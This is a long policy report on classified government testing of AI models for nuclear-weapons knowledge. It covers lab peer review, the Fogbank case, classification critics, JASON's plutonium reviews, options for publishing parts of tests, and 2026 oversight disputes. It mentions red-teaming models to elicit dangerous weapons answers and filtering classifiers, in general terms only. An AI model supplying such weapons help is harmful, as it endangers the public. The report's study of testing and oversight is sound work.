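Cleared scientists can repeat, compare, correct and build on one another's work, and classified journals help them do so. Los Alamos runs one called *Weapons Review Letters*. The Pentagon had a broader one, the *Journal of Defense Research*, which began in 1969. According to a Department of Defense memo, it was meant to make the peer-reviewed results of classified research selectively available and to keep an archive for future researchers. The deputy secretary of defense judged it "mission essential". The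 Federation of American Scientists found that most of its contents still seem to be classified, although the table of contents for its first decade is public.

The three weapons laboratories also review each other's work, and they have relied on these reviews much more since underground testing ended. Los Alamos and Livermore both design the nuclear parts of warheads, so each has people who can find mistakes in the other's calculations. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) judged this peer review "healthy and robust". It recommended that the two laboratories keep independent design teams using different methods, because such teams had produced innovations and raised confidence in the weapons when they worked on a common problem.

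The committee also found weaknesses. Except for major reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when a review was necessary, who should take part or what to do with the findings. Sandia's written guidance called for outside experts, but the laboratory could have included more of them. In a design study for a new warhead, experts from the competing laboratories could not criticise each other's ideas before the final designs went to the NNSA, which reduced the study's value.

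The laboratories could test AI models in the same way. Los Alamos and Livermore could each write a set of questions, try to elicit dangerous answers from the same model, and mark each other's work before the NNSA reported to the company. This would catch many mistakes in the answer keys and show how much the result depended on who did the testing. The NNSA has not said whether it does anything like this. Its counterterrorism office is responsible for the AI tests, so the weapons programme's review practices may not have carried over.

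Even good reviewers would have less evidence for judging AI tests than they have for judging warheads. Weapons designers can check their calculations against decades of archived data from real explosions. AI testers have no comparable records of people trying to build a weapon with a model's help, so a reviewer can confirm that a model's answer is correct but not that it would have made a difference to such an attempt.

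Need-to-know rules also limit what cleared scientists can learn from each other. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) described in its magazine a search tool, now a chatbot, that covers more than two million documents on the laboratory's classified network. One obstacle for its developers was making sure that each user had both the clearance and the need to know for each file. The documents date back to the 1940s, and most of the people who wrote them are no longer at the laboratory. The tool's manager estimated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue them by hand.

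### Fogbank

Secret knowledge can also disappear. The usual example is Fogbank, a material in the W76 warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government will not disclose what Fogbank is or what it does. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit, the NNSA's predecessors made the material in the 1980s and kept few records of the process. The production plant closed in the 1990s, and almost everyone with expertise in making Fogbank retired or left. The NNSA needed Fogbank again when it began refurbishing the W76 in 2000.

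The NNSA knew that making Fogbank was risky and planned to build a new plant early, practise in a small pilot plant and develop a substitute material. The new plant opened about a year late, and the NNSA did less work in the pilot plant than planned and put off work on the substitute until 2007. In March of that year it discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO estimated the extra cost at $69 million, made up of $22 million to fix production, $23 million for the substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready while it waited.

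The NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe for Fogbank, in answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It blamed the difficulty of starting any complex production line from scratch, made worse by the loss of experienced staff, and said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. But Los Alamos's own *Nuclear Weapons Journal* reported the same year that the NNSA had lost virtually all of its institutional knowledge of the material, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The Center read GAO's findings as evidence that poor planning mattered at least as much as lost skills.

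GAO attributed the loss of Fogbank expertise to poor records, departed staff and bad management, and did not blame secrecy. Ordinary manufacturers also lose the knowledge needed to make their products. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, was just as secret, but its staff documented every process in detail, and Los Alamos still uses those records. The Fogbank case therefore does not show that classified knowledge is bound to be lost.

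Secrecy probably made the loss harder to repair, however. An open industry that loses a technique may be able to recover it from textbooks, competitors, former suppliers or university courses. Fogbank had one customer, and few people were allowed to know about it, so once they had left there were few other places to look. In a review after an earlier warhead programme, the NNSA had warned staff not to assume they could repeat something just because the agency had done it before. The agency made that assumption in 2000, when it dropped the substitute material because it was confident it could make Fogbank again.

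The people who spent a year red teaming Claude presumably learned which approaches got useful answers out of a model and which didn't. If Trump's February 2026 order ended that work and they moved to other jobs, the NNSA has only what they wrote down, and no outside laboratory has a copy.

### The critics of nuclear secrecy

Official bodies have criticised the classification system for decades. In December 1993 the Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, launched an Openness Initiative to "lift the veil of Cold War secrecy", and the National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) came out of the re-examination that followed. Its main principle was "high fences around narrow areas", which means guarding a few sharply defined subjects very strictly and reducing or ending classification of the subjects around them. The Council and the department estimated that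 the department held about 280 million pages of classified documents, which its reviewers would have needed 9,000 years to get through.

The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, studied secrecy across the government and concluded that officials could protect secrets better if they kept fewer. Government Executive's *Panel* (1997) reported that the commission had found that leaks were "almost routine" and that neither the public nor people inside government trusted the system. The commission wanted officials to weigh the costs and benefits of keeping each secret. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, it proposed that information stay classified for only 10 years unless an agency renewed the decision, and for more than 30 only if the agency could show that release would cause harm. Twenty years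 later, a witness who had also testified to the commission told Congress that most of its recommendations "never happened", according to testimony on Unredacted.

The commission was concerned with cost, trust and leaks. The historian of science Peter Galison (2004), in *Removing Knowledge*, asked whether anyone can remove knowledge from circulation at all. He called classification "antiepistemology", the art of preventing the transmission of knowledge, in contrast to epistemology, the study of how people gain it. In his view, classifiers face a dilemma. If they classify whole subjects, secret documents pile up so fast that they hamper industry and the government's own work. If they classify only particular facts, the surrounding knowledge remains public and people can work out what is missing. He compared classifying particular facts to making a picture unreadable by removing its vital pixels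 one at a time.

Language models make the second half of the dilemma worse, because they are good at combining public sources and filling gaps, but they have little effect on the first half. A laboratory that responded by classifying every question it had put to a model, and every score, would be accumulating the kind of classified pile Galison described.

Galison also argued that secrecy protects bad ideas. He thought that the atomic aeroplane and the X-ray laser depended on scientific assumptions that were bound to fail, and that open international review would have ended both projects before they cost billions of dollars. This is plausible, but expensive open projects fail too, and he did not compare the failure rates of secret and open projects. His own examples also include a discovery that came from classified work, when satellites watching for secret Soviet nuclear tests detected gamma-ray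 bursts, now a major subject in astrophysics.

A review of Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*, a history of American nuclear secrecy, in the Los Angeles Review of Books concluded that the country's secrets "have not always made its citizens more secure" and put the cost of classification at roughly $20 billion a year. Galison gives $5.5 billion as the cost of keeping classified documents secure in 2001, though the two figures may not cover the same things.

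### The case for secret questions

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A good test concentrates on what is difficult and important about building a weapon, so a weapons programme could learn from the questions alone where to direct its effort. The Energy Department presumably had the same reason for blacking out the Nth Country bibliography. Published questions could also end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores.

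Galison describes a case where secrecy worked. Before the United States entered the Second World War, nuclear scientists agreed among themselves to stop publishing on fission. He credits this with leaving German scientists to struggle with heavy water in their reactor research throughout the war, when graphite would have been far more useful. The agreement covered ordinary research results, not weapon designs, which suggests that small facts can matter a great deal.

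Galison cites a 1970 Pentagon task force, headed by the physicist Frederick Seitz, which pointed out that Britain and China had developed thermonuclear weapons despite all-out American and Soviet efforts to control them. The task force thought even unilateral disclosure would be better than the existing system. It also noted that the United States had led in fields it had opened up, such as transistors and nuclear reactors.

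The critics and defenders disagree less about AI tests than these examples suggest. Weapon design would fall inside almost any version of the National Research Council's high fence, so the council's recommendation is compatible with keeping the questions secret. But it is a reason not to extend that secrecy to the method, the scores and the failures.

### Publishing part of a test

GAO gave Congress a classified report on Fogbank in January 2009, then worked with the NNSA and the Pentagon to produce a public version by early March. The public version disclosed the dates, costs and management failures, which the NNSA and its critics could then debate without revealing what Fogbank is. The NNSA could separate the secret parts of a report on testing a model in the same way.

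Scientists at Los Alamos do something similar with individual papers. Spivey (2026), in *An academic approach*, describes two collections that first appeared in *Weapons Review Letters*, one of 46 papers on the Manhattan Project and one of 35 papers on early fusion research. An open journal also published 23 papers from the first collection and 14 from the second. Most of these papers are about events from the 1930s to the 1950s, so a smaller share of the papers from a current test could probably be published.

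The NNSA could also keep the questions and answers secret but publish the method, including how experts chose the questions and marked the answers, how many attempts the model had, and how often two markers disagreed. Cleared testers elsewhere could then repeat the work, and academics could criticise the design or apply it to harmless subjects, but outsiders still could not find mistakes in the answer key. Publishing the questions but not the answers would let outsiders put the questions to any model, but it would reveal what the testers thought worth asking.

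Publishing scores without the questions would let readers follow a trend, provided that the testers kept the questions the same. If they replaced the questions each year, a rising score might mean only that the new ones were easier. Readers would also need to know how many questions there were. Suppose one model scores 40 per cent and its successor 55. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points with 100 questions and about 25 points with 30. The 15-point rise would be just outside the margin of error with 100 questions, but could easily be chance with 30.

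If the NNSA published models' scores, a would-be bomb-maker could use them to choose the model that knows the most about nuclear weapons. Galison's account of how classifiers think suggests that delaying publication could address this problem. Classifiers distinguish "objective" secrets, such as scientific facts, which last a long time, from "subjective" ones, such as the date of a military operation, which are brief and soon lose their value. An answer about weapon design is an objective secret, but a model's score is closer to a subjective one because companies replace their models within a year or two. The NNSA could publish the score once a company had withdrawn the model. This would not work for models with published weights, since nobody can withdraw those.

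Sanitised lists leave out the secret itself and describe what tends to surround it. The Department of Energy has a public booklet of subjects and key words that may indicate nuclear secrets in a document, but warns that it "will not help you determine what is and what isn't classified". The list of indicators behind Anthropic's classifier works on the same principle, though it is not public. People can use such a list to build monitoring tools, but it contains no measurements, so they can't use it to tell whether one model is more dangerous than another.

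Sharing among cleared testers preserves the most knowledge but reaches the fewest people. The laboratories and the government's TRAINS taskforce could pool questions, transcripts and failed approaches, and a classified journal could keep them for testers ten years from now. Developers would still have to accept the results without being able to check them, and university researchers, who do much of the work on how to test AI models, would learn nothing.

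| What the testers share | Repeat | Compare | Correct | Build on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method only | Cleared testers only | No | Outsiders can fault the method but not the answers | Yes, with new questions |
| Scores only | No | Yes, while the questions stay the same | No | Slightly, to calibrate public tests |
| Sanitised list | No | No | Developers can report false alarms | Yes, for monitoring tools |
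| Public version of a secret report | No | Only if it gives figures | Outsiders can dispute the reasoning | Partly |
| Everything, among cleared testers | Yes, for them | Yes, for them | Yes, for them | Yes, for them |

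## Who can check a classified test

Even if the NNSA shared everything among cleared testers, the public would still need someone outside the programme to check whether the tests were any good. That person would have to read the questions and answers to show that a test was poor. Showing that a company influenced the test would require contracts, emails and dates, most of which contain no nuclear secrets. An honest answer to one question would be enough to establish whether the NNSA has stopped testing, but nobody has publicly obtained one since Trump ordered agencies to stop working with Anthropic in February 2026.

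### Who may look inside

| Checker | Can see Restricted Data | What starts an inquiry | What the public usually sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congressional committees | Members and cleared staff can | The committee's own interest | Open hearings, letters and laws |
| Energy Department inspector general | Cleared staff can | A complaint or the office's own plan | A report, or sometimes only a summary |
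| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Cleared staff can | Usually a request from Congress | A public version of the report |
| Courts | A judge can read documents in private | A lawsuit | The ruling |
| People who request records | No | A request | Whatever the agency releases |
| Press | No | A tip or a question | Whatever reporters can confirm |

Congress has the most power to check these tests. Its armed services committees write the laws that authorise the NNSA's programmes, and its appropriations committees set their funding. Either can question the NNSA's head behind closed doors or require a report by law. But few members or staff know both weapons physics and AI, and the office that tests models is small compared with the warhead programme. A member who heard something alarming in a classified briefing could not repeat it to voters. Biden's 2024 memorandum ordered annual assessments,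 but these were due to go to the President, so Congress would have had to ask for them even before Trump rescinded the memorandum.

The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, is the natural place for a cleared tester to report that someone softened a result. The tester could do this without breaking the secrecy laws, as a call to a newspaper would. But the inspector general's auditors are better at examining contracts and management than at judging an answer about weapons, and a president can dismiss the inspector general. Trump did this in January 2025, when he removed more than a dozen other inspectors general as well.

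GAO has shown that it can examine the NNSA's internal work, as in its audit of Fogbank. According to Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, GAO reported in February 2026 that NNSA employees doubted the schedule for a new plutonium plant in South Carolina. GAO does not appear to have published an audit of the tests of AI models for nuclear knowledge.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy criticises the June 2026 order on testing models for hacking ability because it requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives GAO no role. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) adds that nobody can obtain the benchmarks or results through freedom of information requests. This describes the order fairly, but GAO's powers come from Congress, so the order does not remove them by omitting GAO. GAO's auditors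 should also find the NNSA easier to examine than the National Security Agency, because intelligence agencies have long resisted GAO's requests.

A court can act only when someone with a legal grievance sues, and a citizen who merely suspects that a classified test was careless probably has none. Judges also tend to defer to officials about what is dangerous, as Judge Warren did in 1979. Courts can help most by enforcing the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records and sue if an agency refuses.

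The Freedom of Information Act has nine exemptions, and several could cover the AI tests. One covers information that another law keeps secret, which includes Restricted Data, and a judge cannot order the release of that data on the ground that the public would benefit. Another protects companies' confidential business information, which might cover the agreement between the NNSA and Anthropic. A third covers officials' internal deliberations. The number of hours the testers worked is not a nuclear secret, but the NNSA might still withhold it under another exemption.

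### The JASON review of plutonium

Independent scientists have examined classified work at the weapons laboratories before and told the public what they concluded. JASON, a group made up mostly of academics that has advised the US government since 1960, did this in the 2000s with plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons.

The plutonium in a nuclear weapon's core, or pit, is radioactive and slowly damages itself. Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2006), a campaign group, said the NNSA had previously accepted a pit lifetime of 45 years. If pits wore out quickly, the country would need a factory to replace them. The NNSA held the evidence on how quickly they aged, and it was also proposing a weapons complex able to make 125 a year.

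Early in 2004 the group asked Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico to sponsor a law that would require an independent review of the laboratories' ageing studies and an unclassified report on it. Congress required a review in the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2005.

*Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the public summary of JASON's work, describes the review. Los Alamos and Livermore first briefed the panel in July 2004. In 2006 the panel examined the laboratories' use of records from old underground tests in January and their statistics in April, then heard their nearly finished conclusions in June. The NNSA had asked six questions, including whether the laboratories were studying the right properties of plutonium, whether their experiments were accurate enough, and whether they had given "scientifically valid and defensible" lifetimes. JASON answered the first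 four in earlier classified reports, mostly with a yes, and recommended changes that the laboratories adopted.

The panel concluded that the laboratories' method for estimating lifetimes was valid and that most types of weapon had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. The remaining types had clear remedies, either proposed or under way. NNSA's press release *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006) gave the laboratories' own, lower estimate of 85 years or more for the majority of pits in most weapons.

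From this the public learned a good deal:

- Outside scientists, thirteen of whom signed the summary, had examined the classified work.
- Their questions and their answers to the main ones were available to read.
- Some weapons fell short of 100 years.
- The panel wanted more checking. Its highest priority was a further peer review of several lifetimes within weeks, and the summary notes that the laboratories had since largely finished it.

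The summary does not identify the weapons that fell short or give the evidence for any single lifetime. JASON also relied on what the laboratories presented to it, so it might have missed a problem that they overlooked or left out. The NNSA chose the questions and paid for the study.

The summary did not end the argument either. An NNSA spokesperson later told a reporter that JASON had "validated the framework" but stressed that its estimates did not cover every type of weapon, according to Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*. In 2014 Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel cited ageing plutonium as a reason to make new pits, but the basis for his concern was classified. In a two-page assessment in 2019, JASON itself called for the country to re-establish pit production "expeditiously". The public could at least compare these claims with a named panel's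 conclusions.

### Unclassified but withheld

Congress ordered another JASON study of plutonium, which the group finished in March 2026. The 2007 summary was marked "approved for public release", but this time the sponsor restricted even the unclassified summary to the NNSA and its contractors.

When campaigners requested JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) under the Freedom of Information Act, the NNSA sent them a copy with the title page intact and two pages of text blacked out, citing the exemption that protects internal deliberations. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that received the redacted copy, objected in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* that two earlier JASON analyses had come with public summaries. The NNSA released the text of those pages on 7 August, about three weeks after sending the redacted copy, but the full report remains secret.

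The hidden text contained no obvious weapons secret. JASON had found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes seen so far "do not call into question present weapons performance". This weakened the case for hurrying to make new pits, which was the campaigners' main point. But the panel also told the NNSA to establish the production capacity it might need for future ageing, which partly supports the agency's plans. Officials may have redacted the text to avoid embarrassment, or because they had not yet decided how to respond. Either way, labelling the summary "unclassified" did not lead to its publication, and people had to ask for it more than once.

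A separate dispute concerns an internal review of pit production that the deputy energy secretary, James Danly, ordered in August 2025. Congress later told the NNSA to hand over a copy of the report, and the campaign group Nukewatch New Mexico sued for it in July 2026.

A JASON-style panel could ask similar questions about AI tests. It could judge whether the NNSA had identified the kinds of help that matter, whether the testers had tried hard enough to get the model to provide them, and whether the conclusions followed from the results. Its answers need not reveal a weapons secret. The plutonium review took 30 months from the first briefing to the public summary. At that pace, a review that began with the first tests of Claude in April 2024 would have produced its summary in October 2026, long after newer models had replaced Claude 3 Sonnet. The panel would therefore do better to review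 the testing method every year or two than to review each model. Congress would also need to require publication of the summary, given what happened in 2026.

### Testers who are also customers

The Energy Department is responsible for testing Claude for danger and has also used it widely. When Anthropic joined the Genesis Mission in December 2025, it offered the department's researchers access to Claude and a team of engineers to build tools for them. Anthropic wrote that the partnership could affect work at all 17 national laboratories. OpenAI's models run on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, whose weapons experts would be obvious candidates to test those models.

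Amazon has even more connections to the tests. It helped prepare Claude for them, supplies the NNSA's classified cloud, and is a major investor in Anthropic. It was also one of two dozen technology companies that joined the Genesis Mission in December, FedScoop reported.

None of this shows that anyone softened a result. The NNSA's counterterrorism office runs the tests, and its job is to find threats, not to make scientists more productive. A laboratory could also keep using a model that had given a dangerous answer about weapons, because the test isn't meant to guard against the laboratory's own staff. But ordinary incentives could still bias the testing. Developers give access voluntarily, so testers who want to see the next model have a reason not to embarrass the company that supplies it. Managers who have announced a partnership would rather not learn that the partner's product is dangerous.

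There could also be pressure to find a model dangerous. An office that looks for nuclear threats may justify its budget more easily if it finds some. And since the government has fought Anthropic in court, a classified finding that Claude was dangerous might look like retaliation, and Anthropic could not publish the evidence to defend itself.

The companies also choose what to announce. Anthropic published its classifier's test scores but not what the red teaming found. The NNSA could correct a misleading announcement, but its policy of not commenting on nuclear information discourages it from discussing details.

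In a 2025 WIRED article on the classifier, Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists welcomed the cooperation between the company and the government but said that the secrecy forces outsiders to put a lot of trust in whoever decides what goes into the classifier. The NNSA specialists who wrote the list may well deserve that trust, but outsiders cannot tell whether the list is too broad or too narrow.

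Khlaaf was more worried about what the companies receive, and questioned whether largely unregulated private firms should gain access to sensitive national security data through such partnerships. For the classifier, the company seems to have received little beyond an unclassified list and general results. Her worry applies more to the broader partnerships, since Anthropic has promoted Claude's ability to draw on fifty years of the department's research. Most of that research is open, but no outsider can check where the boundary between open and restricted research lies in practice.

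Wendin Smith of the NNSA responded to WIRED that the agency's nuclear expertise put it in a unique position to help deploy protective tools. Anthropic responded that its work with the agency lets it assess risks and build safeguards early. Both statements may be true, but they don't cover who would notice if the partnership went wrong.

### Secret arrangements in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the same concerns spread from nuclear tests to the government's whole approach to AI safety. On 4 August White House staff briefed leading companies on the voluntary system for reviewing new models that Trump had ordered in June. The government did not plan to publish the system, and only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The next day Defense One described the arrangements as "secret safety measures". *As AI models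 break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy, while the companies proposed ideas that would help them keep winning federal contracts.

Citing leaked details, Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the government's AI review system appears to leave out models with published weights and that a mix of officials, rather than one agency, will run the reviews. A person familiar with the briefing told her that nobody had clearly defined the "national-security risk" that brings a model under the system. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether dangerous nuclear knowledge would count as such a risk.

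The system had critics on opposite sides of the regulation debate. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said in an interview excerpted in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public could not judge the quality of the benchmarks or see which organisations were shaping the system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the system a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A more practical objection was that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Officials said at the briefing that they would hold a public event to promote the system, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

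An opinion piece in Semafor suggested that the government had little to hide yet, because it was still working out how to evaluate the models. If so, publishing a draft would have done little harm and brought in useful criticism. The case for secrecy is stronger for the benchmark itself. Hickok, who opposes most of the arrangement, accepts that a published benchmark would let adversaries learn which attacks the government can and cannot detect.

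The government's unclassified testing has also become less open. In June the administration told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed, according to a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of Congress from both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wanted the centre to publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify the block on reports, the removal of documents about its testing agreements, and the ousting of two of the centre's leaders, and set a deadline of 1 September (Khanna, 2026).

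This episode came close to testing whether outsiders can find out when the government quietly stops something. The press learned of it from insiders within days, and members of Congress followed. But the centre had not resumed publishing when AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* appeared on 8 November. By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Two former officials told AP that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this will bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear that politicians will mute its findings.

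The NNSA's tests would be harder to follow than the centre's work. The centre used to publish its reports, so readers could see when they stopped. The NNSA never published any, and a cleared employee who talks to a reporter about the tests risks much more than a Commerce Department employee would.

### Proposals and bills

On 9 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu on how to fix June's Executive Order 14409. Her main complaint is that the director of the National Security Agency helps set the secret standard for hacking ability and also decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. She wants the Defense Department to have federally funded research centres do the testing. A centre would receive the model directly from the developer, test it in an isolated system and keep full logs. It would then report in secret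 that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was undetermined. The director would still make the final decision.

The government already works this way when it buys cloud computing. Independent assessors examine the product, and officials decide whether to accept the risk. Liu suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year, and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The Commerce Department's testing centre gets $10 million a year.

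Liu's proposal covers cyber risk and would suit nuclear tests less well. She argues that federally funded research centres are independent because their money comes from the agencies that sponsor them, not from AI developers. But the three weapons laboratories are such centres, sponsored by the Energy Department, and they use the developers' products. A nuclear version would need to divide the work differently, perhaps with one laboratory writing the questions, a second testing the model, and a panel like JASON reviewing both. Her assessors would help to catch errors, but they would report only to the government, so the public would learn no more than it does now.

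Her second proposal would be easier for the NNSA to copy. The order lets the government and companies choose "trusted partners" who get early access to powerful models, and she wants the government's standards institute to publish the criteria for choosing them. She cites a cybersecurity partnership that the government set up in 2021 without clear membership rules. Its first members came largely from the biggest cloud and security companies, and according to the Federation of American Scientists memo, the government's advisers later called for clearer requirements. The NNSA could likewise publish what a developer must do to receive its list of nuclear risk indicators, without publishing the list.

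Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep their red-teaming benchmarks classified but publish a simple measure, such as computing power or general capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. For nuclear risk, that measure could be a public score on general nuclear engineering, as long as nobody treated a low score as proof of safety.

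Several bills would write such arrangements into law. The most relevant to the nuclear laboratories is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme for the most advanced AI systems, including classified tests, and would require developers to take part before releasing a model. Companies that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day. Developers could no longer punish the testers by withdrawing their models, which would remove one conflict of interest, but the department would still have another because it would be both a tester and a customer.

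The other proposals would mostly put oversight elsewhere:

- The FRONTIER Act would give it to a civilian-led federal body. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, said AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".
- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits, security testing and more openness from developers.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it received a report of a serious incident.

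A civilian body would be easier for the public to question, but it could not judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons without the NNSA's experts. For tests of nuclear knowledge, it could at most audit the process, for instance by confirming that the NNSA had tested each model before its release.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has not become law, and there is no sign that either chamber has voted on it. On 29 September 2026, the day Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats made gains in the November midterm elections, and any committees they take over will be able to demand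 documents from the NNSA without a new law.
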